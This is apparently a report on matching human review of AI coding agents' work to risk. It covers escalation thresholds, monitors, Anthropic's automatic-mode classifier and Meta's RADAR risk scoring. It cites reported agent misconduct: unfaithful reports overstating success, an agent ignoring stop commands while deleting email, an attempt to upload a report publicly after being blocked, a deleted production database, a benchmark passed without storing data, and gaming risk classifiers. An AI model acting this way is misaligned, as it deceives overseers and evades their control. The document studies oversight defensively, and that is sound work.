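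Suppose a test using those invoices fails after artifact 14. The build system blocks the merge, and the agent tries to repair the change. If the repair doesn't work, an engineer receives the failing invoice, the change and a record of what the agent tried. The engineer decides whether the code, the test or the requirement is wrong. The agent then restarts from the last version that passed, with the rounding rule added to its instructions, and reruns all the tests.

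The team has to choose how long the agent may keep trying before it calls a person. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, successful recovery attempts took a median of five steps and failed attempts took 12. A limit of about ten steps would have let at least half of the successful attempts finish and cut short at least half of the failed ones. Newer models may need a different limit.

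The agent shouldn't decide whether a failed test matters. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, agents usually dismissed a failure in their own final tests and rarely checked whether the test had been failing before their change. Zhao and colleagues found that visible error signals were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late to recover in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

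A monitor can be simple. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a rule that flags any sequence of three commands repeated at least three times. The rule flagged every task on which Google's Gemini never submitted an answer and raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. Other monitors evaluate what an action would do. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A monitor blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. Claude could continue once the user named another destination.

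An agent that is unsure of its work might ask a person whether to round tax on each item or on the total. Only the work that depends on the answer has to wait. The answer should go into the written requirements so that later work follows it too.

This trigger works only if the agent recognises and admits the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work. The paper also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated the agent's success.

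A monitor can check these reports. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim with the record of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The monitor can detect a false claim that the agent ran a test, but it may not detect an honest misunderstanding of the rounding policy.

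Whatever triggers a pause, the pause has to stop the agent. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one whose decision controls whether the work can continue. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes an incident in which an agent began deleting a user's email and continued despite repeated stop commands from the user's phone. By the time the user reached a computer and ended the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages.

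Restarting can cause harm too. If an agent stops after emailing 60 of 200 invoices, it mustn't email those 60 customers again when it restarts. Jarmak solves this by recording each outside action under a fixed identifier before the agent attempts it. A retry uses the same identifier, so the receiving service can recognise the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes each request afresh, so an identifier derived from the request's text might change. The invoice number would be safer.

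### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when an agent should call a person. Three quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the agent's work is correct.
- c_l is the cost of a review.
- c_w is the cost of a fault that goes through.

If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it calls a person, the cost is c_l, assuming that the person always gets the right answer. Calling is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to

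p < 1 − c_l/c_w

In the running example, an artifact has a 3% chance of a fault, so p is 0.97. A review is worthwhile if a fault causes more than 1/0.03, or about 33, times as much work as the review. For a 20-minute review, that is about 11 hours.

Reviewers miss faults, however. The following extension is not in the paper. If a reviewer catches a share d of faults, a review prevents an expected loss of only d(1 − p)c_w, and the rule becomes

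p < 1 − c_l/(d × c_w)

| Share of faults the reviewer catches | A fault must cost more than | With a 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 reviews | 11 hours |
| 50% | 67 reviews | 22 hours |
| 13.6% | 245 reviews | 82 hours |

The last row uses the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. That rate may be too low for a careful review of finished code, but the row shows how much weaker the case for calling a reviewer is when the reviewer is poor at finding problems.

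The 3% fault rate is an average, and a signal is useful because it separates riskier artifacts from safer ones. Suppose the signal flags 40% of faulty artifacts and 2% of sound ones. A flagged artifact then has about a 38% chance of being faulty, and an unflagged one has about a 1.9% chance. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing flagged artifacts is worthwhile once a fault costs more than 2.6 times as much as a review, and reviewing unflagged ones is worthwhile once it costs more than 54 times as much. Between those two figures, failure-only escalation (reviewing only flagged artifacts) costs less than reviewing everything or reviewing nothing.

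This calculation treats each artifact on its own. If a fault also spoils later work, c_w must include the rework, which makes review worthwhile sooner.

### How well models judge when to ask

To follow the rule, an agent must estimate p well and compare it with the right threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both abilities in eight models from four families, using five datasets of human decisions. Four covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. The fifth, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check. Content filters prevented two models from being tested on some datasets. None of the tasks involved software.

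Each question came with a hint giving a simple prediction rule's accuracy in similar cases, such as 91%. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, and called this its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint put accuracy at 100%. Neither size nor family predicted the result. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

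Nobody had told the models how serious a mistake would be or how much work a review would take, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a team that replaces one model with another could get far more or far fewer calls under the same written policy.

The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

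Small errors in an agent's estimate of its chance of being right matter most when faults are expensive. If a fault costs 100 times as much as a review, the agent should ask for a review whenever that chance falls below 99%. An agent that overestimates the chance by two percentage points will go ahead when the true figure is 97%, so the risk of a fault is 3%, three times the acceptable level.

Better instructions helped. In one test, the researchers told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the models should escalate whenever their chance of being right was below 75%. The researchers also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often the models chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

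| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did nothing for Qwen because it made better predictions but also escalated less.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and choose accordingly. Qwen then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film dataset, which it hadn't seen in training.

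When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it scored only 48% to 68%. The training taught the model to use a known error rate but not to estimate one. A coding agent rarely gets a reliable error rate for the change it has just written, but a team could supply one from past reviews of similar work.

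### How much review a reliability target requires

An agent's confidence can still be useful if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review this could save. Their framework, READY, sends an agent's least confident answers to a person and finds the least review needed to meet a chosen reliability target.

Reliability here means the share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together get right. If the agent handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then

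reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. They assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time and did not measure actual reviews. They chose each system's confidence cutoff using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases people didn't review, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%.

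Both combinations exceeded the target, partly because the researchers built in a safety margin. Sonnet 5 reached an estimated 85.6% with less review than GPT-5.4, which reached 82.8%. The savings depend on the target and on how finely a system reports its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cutoff met the target except sending every case to a person.

Confidence also became much less useful at higher reliability targets. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the study's assumption about reviewers capped every arrangement at 90% reliability. These percentages don't apply directly to software teams, which would probably want a higher target than any in the study and whose agents may start from a much higher accuracy. But a team can still check whether an agent's low-confidence work contains more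 faults than the rest before letting the agent decide when to ask for help.

### Claude Code's automatic mode

Claude Code's automatic mode uses the classifier from the experiment with 1,053 testers instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic made this mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026.

According to Anthropic, some actions, such as reading files, searching code and editing files inside the project, skip the classifier because they carry little risk. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent, or for hostile text on a web page, to manipulate the classifier into approving an action.

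The classifier makes a quick first judgment that leans towards blocking, and if it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, this second stage reduced false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on the 52 cases of overreach mentioned earlier from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

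When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent either looks for a safer way to continue on its own or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if it is running where nobody can answer.

These limits keep false alarms from interrupting people constantly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before 20 were blocked by mistake. But the limits count only blocked actions, so a dangerous action that the classifier allows doesn't count toward them.

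In the session data described earlier, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones, which favours the automatic mode. These aren't rates for all sessions, because the data covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

The difference matters because the systems might flag the two modes at different rates. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, then 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful. If they flagged 2,625 automatic sessions, also including all 63, the share would be 2.4%. The automatic mode would look much safer even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each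 mode, so readers can't rule this out.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose the automatic one may have given the agent different work. People in manual mode didn't always approve every action, either. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The data is therefore better evidence about how people typically use the two modes than about careful human approval. To compare the modes directly, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one or the other and count harm across all their sessions.

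### Faults that raise no alarm

Automatic mode wouldn't catch the missing cent. The agent introduced the rounding error by editing a file inside the project, and such edits never reach the classifier, which checks for harmful actions, not incorrect arithmetic. The agent's tests pass and the agent is confident, so neither of the other triggers calls a person.

The main weakness of calling a person only when something fails is that some faults raise no alarm. In the earlier illustration, alarms go off for 40% of faulty artifacts. A build of 40 artifacts would raise about 1.3 alarms, so a person would do far fewer than 40 reviews. But the build would contain 1.2 faults on average, of which 0.72 would raise no alarm, and about 52% of builds would contain at least one of these undetected faults.

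Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct if the agent wrote the tests. *FeatureArc* identified 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, wrote tests that covered every requirement and passed them all, but still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In 54% of these stages, the cause was faulty logic or a misread specification. The invoice test that expects 99 cents has the same problem, because it covers the right behaviour but expects the wrong answer.

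Security faults can be silent too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 such cases in agents' work. Some agents renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous code in place. In 22 cases, the agent left out an entire protection that the task required but the existing code contained no sign of.

Running the agent several times and comparing the results may not reveal its mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* describes tasks on which a model submitted an answer in all five attempts and got every one wrong. The five answers to each task resembled one another much more than answers to unrelated tasks did. That comparison is weak, since any two answers to the same task should share some code. Still, agreement between attempts is poor evidence of correctness if the model misreads the task the same way each time.

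*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why better testing alone can't solve the problem. A test checks software against written requirements under assumed conditions. The requirements may leave out something people want, and the conditions may differ from those in actual use. Even a mathematical proof that the software meets its requirements wouldn't rule out either possibility.

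In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test data was predictable, so the program regenerated it instead. Nobody had thought to write down the requirement that the program store what its users give it.

Adding more reviewing agents can't fully solve this if they all rely on the same incomplete requirements. Somebody has to bring in outside information, such as the accounts department's invoices or a customer complaint.

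Unreported faults do more harm when the agent keeps building on the same code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents 69 tasks, each made up of five to 15 large requests on one codebase. Each new request started from whatever code the agent had left after the previous one. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got every request right in only 18.5% of its attempts. If people were called only after a reported failure, a false report of success would let the next request start from faulty code.

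### Alarms that come too late

Some faults raise an alarm only after a person can no longer prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those 60, the agent had a high degree of autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

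The study also counts 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected other work or people. In one, an agent reversed the logic of a login check, so the check blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. The flaw reached more than 170 applications, and one of them exposed 18,697 users' records.

These counts don't show how common such failures are, because journalists and the public report some kinds of incident more than others. Some of the incidents also involve chatbots and other systems that have little to do with software development. But the incidents do show that a visible failure and a well-meaning user aren't enough to prevent harm if the action finishes before anyone can respond.

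Zhao and colleagues measured how early a monitor could detect failures in coding runs. When the monitor classified a run as unrecoverable, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures while the run was still recoverable, depending on the information it had. The median gap between the decisive error and the point when the run became unrecoverable was only one step, so agents had little time to recover.

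Those runs took place in a test environment, where a late alarm only wastes computing time. Actions that a team can't undo still need approval in advance, even if people review everything else only after an alarm.

### Auditing work that raised no alarm

A team that otherwise reviews only flagged work can audit a sample of the unflagged work to estimate how many faults it misses. Reviewers should read the sampled artifacts as carefully as flagged ones, and the agent shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which artifacts are in it.

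Suppose a team has 1,000 unflagged artifacts, reviews 100 and finds one fault. If reviewers catch every fault, the best estimate is ten in the whole collection. If they catch only half, it is 20. In general,

estimated silent faults = unflagged artifacts × (faults found ÷ artifacts sampled) ÷ detection rate

If reviewers find one fault in a sample of 100, they could find faults in anywhere from almost none to about 5% of the whole collection if they checked all of it, so a team needs more evidence before it relaxes its reviews.

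The team also has to know the detection rate, which it can measure by planting known faults in the sample. Natural faults are too rare for this. In Jarmak's example from testing automated graders, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A team can sample risky kinds of work, such as tax calculations, more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the total. It should still sample the kinds that seem safe, because the alarms are likely to miss a fault in code that everyone considers routine.

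Auditing a tenth of the unflagged artifacts would add about four reviews to the build of 40, for a total of about five with the 1.3 alarms. The audit would directly catch at most a tenth of the silent faults, so most of its value comes from what the team does with the results. If an auditor finds the missing cent, the team should fix the rounding, add the accounts department's invoices to the tests and look for the same misunderstanding elsewhere.

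There is little direct evidence on audit samples of coding agents' work. The nearest support comes from Chatrath and colleagues, whose results show that a rule for skipping review can look good on past work and still need checking on new work. They tested each confidence cutoff on cases they hadn't used to choose it. One system, GLM-5.2, seemed to need people to review only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability on the new cases was 76.2%, just above the target, but the estimate was too uncertain to show with confidence that the system met the target. Across all systems and targets, 46% of cutoffs chosen without a safety margin passed this test, compared with 95% of those chosen with one.

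### Keeping reviewers in practice

People who review only when an alarm goes off may become worse at it. They get less practice at finding faults and know less about the code because they haven't followed its development, yet they have to take over when the work is hardest. Researchers who study automation call it an irony that a more reliable system leaves people less prepared for its failures.

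The incident study includes a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. During 37 minutes of automated driving on the final trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite repeated warnings. This shows a person withdrawing from supervision after a long period without problems. It doesn't show that the driver had become less skilled, and a code reviewer has a different task and more time to think. It remains uncertain whether programmers lose reviewing skill, and how quickly.

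Failure-only escalation could also make reviewers more alert, if people miss more faults when faults are rare. In the earlier illustration, about 38% of flagged artifacts contain a fault, compared with 3% of all artifacts. Reviewers may be less alert when they audit unflagged artifacts, since fewer than 2% of those contain a fault. Planting faults in the audit sample would make faults less rare and give reviewers practice, especially if the team shows them afterwards what they missed.

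Practicing on isolated artifacts won't replace knowing the whole system. An engineer who has never seen the code that handles taxes can't quickly decide what to do when it fails at night. The team could rotate audits so that each person who answers alarms regularly reads the code they are responsible for. It could also have them occasionally work through a past failure from the first signal to the restart. Both take time away from other work, and a team should include that time when it estimates how much work failure-only escalation requires.

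## Matching the amount of review to the risk of each change

One project can use per-artifact review, phase-end review and failure-only escalation at the same time. In the invoice export, a person could check the tax calculation before anything else uses it, look over the file writer at the end of the building phase, and check the button's label only if a test fails. The same agent can build all three parts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of autonomy by what a person still approves, from every suggested line of code to only the policies that govern the agent. The paper points out that the levels describe how people use an agent, so one agent can work at several of them.

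### Four questions about each artifact

A team can sort its artifacts by how much harm a fault would do, whether anyone could undo it, how new the work is, and how easily a test would expose a fault.

| Artifact | Harm from a fault | Can the team undo it? | How new is the work? | Would a test expose a fault? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button label | Small | Yes | Routine | Yes | Only if something fails |
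| File writer | Moderate | Yes | Partly new | Yes, by importing a real file | At the end of the phase |
| Tax calculation | Large | Not once customers have paid | New | Only with answers from the accounts department | Before anything uses it |
| Emailing invoices | Large | No | New | In part | Before merging, and again before the first email |

These questions fit the earlier rule for when a review is worth the effort. The possible harm and how easily the change can be undone determine how serious a fault would be. Novelty makes a fault more likely, and good tests make it less likely that one remains at review.

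Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of all faults. If a change to a tax calculation has a 10% chance of a fault that would take 40 hours to fix, reviewing it saves an average of two hours of repair work. If a change to a button label has a 1% chance of a fault that would take half an hour to fix, reviewing it saves an average of nine seconds.

People can sort 40 artifacts by hand. Meta's engineers and agents produce far too many changes for that, so the company uses software to sort them.

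### How Meta predicts risk

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious failure in software that people are using. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the score has let engineers release low-risk changes during periods such as the holiday shopping week, when some teams used to ban nearly all changes.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to calculate the score. Meta's older formula used roughly a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touched, whether those files had been involved in an incident before, and how experienced the author was. The best of the newer methods was a language model trained on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. The model takes the title, the test plan and the code as input, and its estimated probability of an incident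 is the score.

The researchers tested both on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents. A team that held back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of the incidents. The scores did much better:

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by the older formula | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

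Even so, most flagged changes were harmless. In the riskiest 10%, only about one change in 140 caused an incident.

Expert judgment did worse than either method. Meta had asked experienced engineers to list the folders where changes were most dangerous. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that changes to those folders made up 27.3% of all changes and caused 38% of incidents. A formula that flagged the same number of changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents. The experts had to label whole folders, so their lists also flagged harmless edits, such as a new comment in a risky file.

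### RADAR, step by step

The risk score is one part of RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that approves some of Meta's lower-risk changes. Suppose RACER, a Meta tool in which an AI agent makes routine code changes, proposes to delete some unused code. Adams and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the change. RACER works from runbooks, which are saved instructions for one type of job, and RADAR treats each runbook as a separate source.
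2. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional review. It also checks the runbook's history and how many of its changes have already gone through that day.
3. RADAR compares the risk score with the limit for that source.
4. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe signs, such as deleted dead code or new tests, and risky ones, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. To approve the change, it must classify every part as safe and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10.
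5. Automatic checks, such as builds and tests, must also pass.
6. The change waits for a set time before it lands, which means that it joins the shared code. A person can still reject it during the delay.

If the change fails at any stage, RADAR sends it to a person for review.

The limits on the risk score are percentiles. P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lower half. Approved runbooks get P50, most other automated sources get P20, and changes written by people get P5 unless their part of the company chooses otherwise. One organisation within Meta has relaxed its limit so much that the score no longer screens out automated changes, so only the language model and the other checks screen them.

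A percentile ranks changes against one another and doesn't show how safe any of them is. In the earlier work, Meta set its cutoffs using three to six months of past changes. If all changes became riskier and Meta recalculated its cutoffs, the P50 cutoff would still admit half of them.

Each runbook needs a good record over the previous 60 days: no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough completed changes to judge it by, so two runbooks that make identical changes can get different treatment. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook limit how far a mistake can spread before someone notices it. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks, including those that have caused incidents and those with "test" in their names, because it doesn't want agents changing its tests unsupervised.

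Some programs apply a fixed rule, such as replacing one function name with another everywhere. After people approve such a program once, its changes can skip both the risk score and the language model.

Changes written by people go through two stages. If a change passes the first, its author can release it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, which is called deferred review. If it also passes a stricter second stage, the author can choose whether to ask for a reviewer. Deferred review can reduce how long a fault remains but can't prevent its effects before the review, so it suits changes that a team can easily reverse.

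### What the results show

Adams and colleagues reported in May 2026 that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

RADAR handles changes that Meta chose for being low-risk, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the lower-scoring half of changes caused five to eight times fewer incidents than the other half, depending on the scoring method. That gap came from sorting alone, since the researchers scored past changes and the scores had no effect on how anyone reviewed them. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and any runbook with a recent incident, and much of what it approves is routine tidying. These factors could explain the rest of the fiftyfold difference, or the automated review could explain part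 of it.

Mockus and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in Meta's data, where changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They don't conclude that reviewers cause incidents, because engineers ask for more reviewers when they already suspect a change is dangerous. This selection effect can make human review look harmful and automated review look good.

Adams and colleagues calculate both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 that it didn't land. Some of those presumably landed after a person reviewed them, but any that were abandoned could not be reverted or cause an incident, so counting them lowers both rates. If none of the 203,570 landed, and the comparison group counted only landed changes, the true ratios would be about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

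During the rollout, Meta also relaxed a risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, and Adams and colleagues say safety didn't suffer. But they don't give the approval rate before the change, and they report reverts and incidents only for the whole rollout, so a modest rise in incidents after the change might not be visible in the totals.

A footnote gives more direct evidence on whether people would have done better. Experts examined every incident among the RADAR changes, and none was "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". Many of these changes had no human reviewer, so Adams and colleagues probably mean that a reviewer wouldn't have caught the faults. If the experts were right, skipping human review caused none of the known incidents.

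This evidence is useful, but it relies on judgments made after the fact, and the experts may have been too pessimistic about reviewers. There may also have been few incidents to examine. If other changes still caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, RADAR's changes would have caused about 18. The footnote doesn't cover reverted changes or unnoticed faults.

To find out what human review adds, Meta could randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and let RADAR handle the others. Because incidents are so rare, the trial would need hundreds of thousands of changes, and people would have to read a large share of them.

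Vercel, a company that hosts websites, uses a language model to label each pull request in one large codebase as high-risk or low-risk, and low-risk ones can merge without a person's approval. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the groups may have differed, and the numbers are too small to show which group did better. Still, the results suggest that review prevented few reverts among low-risk changes.

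Vercel's reviewers also had more time for the changes they still reviewed. Each now handled about five pull requests a week instead of 13, and large high-risk changes got their first review after nine hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This may be the main benefit of sorting changes by risk, although Vercel doesn't say how many of the concerns were real problems.

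### A time that fell by "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that the median was 330% longer with human review, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%.

Time spent waiting for and undergoing review reportedly fell by 35%, which is possible. Neither figure isolates the effect of RADAR, because simple changes would probably close sooner under any system.

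### SCOPE, a design with more human judgment

Greiler, in *SCOPE*, proposes a different way to match review to risk. (The name stands for Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation.) A change can go through up to four stages:

- Initial review: before the agent writes any code, the team reads the request, specification or plan and decides how much oversight the change needs.
- Agent review: other AI models and automatic checks examine the code.
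- Developer review: the developer who directed the agent inspects the result and judges whether it is right.
- Independent review: other team members question the change and the checks it has already had.

The team writes its decision in an oversight record and can revise it at any later stage. Many changes may need only two or three stages, and the initial review and agent review may be enough for a low-risk change.

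SCOPE also includes what Greiler calls alignment need, or how much the rest of the team has to know about a change or agree with it. A new internal data format might be easy to test and reverse, but everyone who writes code for the invoice export has to understand it. RADAR has no equivalent rule. Adams and colleagues think that automated review has reduced shared knowledge at Meta only slightly so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that the loss could grow as RADAR handles more changes.

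The two designs ask for human effort at different points:

| | RADAR | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code exists | People set the rules and approve automated sources | The team considers the individual change |
| Who decides how much review a change gets | Software applies the rules | The team, which can revise its decision |
| Low-risk code | Often nobody reads it | Often nobody reads it, but the team has considered the request |
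| Higher-risk code | A person reviews it in the usual way | The developer checks it in detail, and colleagues may then challenge it |

SCOPE is more likely than RADAR to prevent the missing cent because someone who knows the billing rules could ask during the initial review how the export should round tax. RADAR would apply only after the agent had chosen how to round it.

Getting this advantage takes time. If four people each spend five minutes on an initial review, they use 20 minutes in total, as much as a whole check in the running example. Doing this for all 40 artifacts would take 800 minutes before anyone looked at any code. A team would do better to hold one initial review for each feature or phase.

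Independent review matters because an agent's code and tests may reflect the same misunderstanding as the developer who directs it, as Greiler argues in *From Peer Review to Self-Review*. Greiler recommends looking for ways the work could be wrong, citing psychology experiments in which this reduced bias more than telling people to be fair. For example, a developer could ask an agent "When would a different rounding rule change the total?" instead of "Is the rounding correct?"

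There is much less evidence for SCOPE than for RADAR. Greiler has tried SCOPE with several teams and is still revising it. Greiler's *Why the Traditional Code Review Model Is Under Strain* describes a version with only three stages. There are no published figures on how many faults SCOPE catches.

### When the label is wrong

If the sorting system labels a dangerous change as safe, the change gets too little review. Vercel designed its classifier to err on the side of caution, but it still labelled about 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low-risk. Some of these would still have needed a person's approval, because Vercel requires it for certain parts of its code regardless of the classifier's label.

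Vercel's classifier labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This works poorly for omissions. If an agent writes code that displays an invoice without checking that the user is allowed to see it, the code may contain no suspicious line.

Meta's score has a related weakness. It is trained on incidents that people noticed and traced to a particular change, so a change with an undiscovered fault counts as safe in the training data. The missing cent could also look safe, since Mockus and colleagues' formula associates small changes, recently created files and long test plans with lower risk. RADAR's other rules might still stop it, particularly the one that excludes code affecting financial reporting.

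The score also leaves out configuration changes, which alter a program's settings rather than its code. Meta says these changes are another large source of incidents and has built separate models for them, which are at an earlier stage.

A correct risk label doesn't guarantee a good review. During Vercel's trial, one rollback followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

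### Small changes that are risky together

A system that scores each change separately can approve changes that are dangerous in combination. In the earlier cents-and-dollars example, both artifacts could get low risk scores. Mockus and colleagues note that many software defects come from unexpected interactions of this kind.

Splitting work into smaller changes makes it easier to review, but it can also lower the risk score without making the work safer. Meta's older formula counts the lines and files in each change, so 30 small changes could all pass without review where one large change would have gone to a reviewer.

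The volume of changes also adds risk. If each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, a runbook that lands 2,000 changes a day has about an 18% chance of causing at least one that day. This assumes the changes fail independently, but a runbook with flawed instructions may repeat the same mistake in every change.

RADAR's daily caps limit this damage, but they apply to each runbook separately, so ten runbooks could still change the same part of the code on the same day. A team could also cap the number of unreviewed changes to each part of the code and have a person review those changes together at the end of the phase.

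### Pressure to label work low-risk

When a risk label determines how long people have to wait, they have a reason to want the low-risk one. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomized trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest changes (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). For about half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to land the change without approval from that reviewer or another suitable one. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

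The number of comments rose by 6.2%, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.6%, while the time from publishing a change to landing it grew by only 0.45%. Paraspatki and colleagues say that authors often rework a change to get it under the limit, which spares them the extra review.

That is good if the rework makes the change safer. But the trial measured the score, not incidents, and an author can lower the score without removing the danger, for example by splitting the change in two.

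Exceptions are another way around a risk label. During three days of restrictions in July 2023, Meta flagged 26% of changes as too risky to land. About a third of those landed anyway after the author chose a reason from an approved list. Authors asked a manager to decide on only 1% of all changes, and managers approved just over a quarter of those. Mockus and colleagues report no major incidents in that period, so the exceptions may well have been sound, but most of them depended on the author's own account.

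An agent told to get its work merged could also learn how to get a low-risk label. It writes the title, description and code that the classifier reads, and any of these could contain misleading text. Vercel removes hidden characters from what its classifier reads and never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar authors, but acknowledges that no single defence is certain to work.

Neither the agent nor the person waiting for the change should have the final say on its risk label. A team can also check whether many changes end up with risk scores just below the limit after several revisions. If so, people or agents may be revising changes to get a lower score, and those changes are good ones to sample for an audit.

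## Changing review frequency as a track record builds

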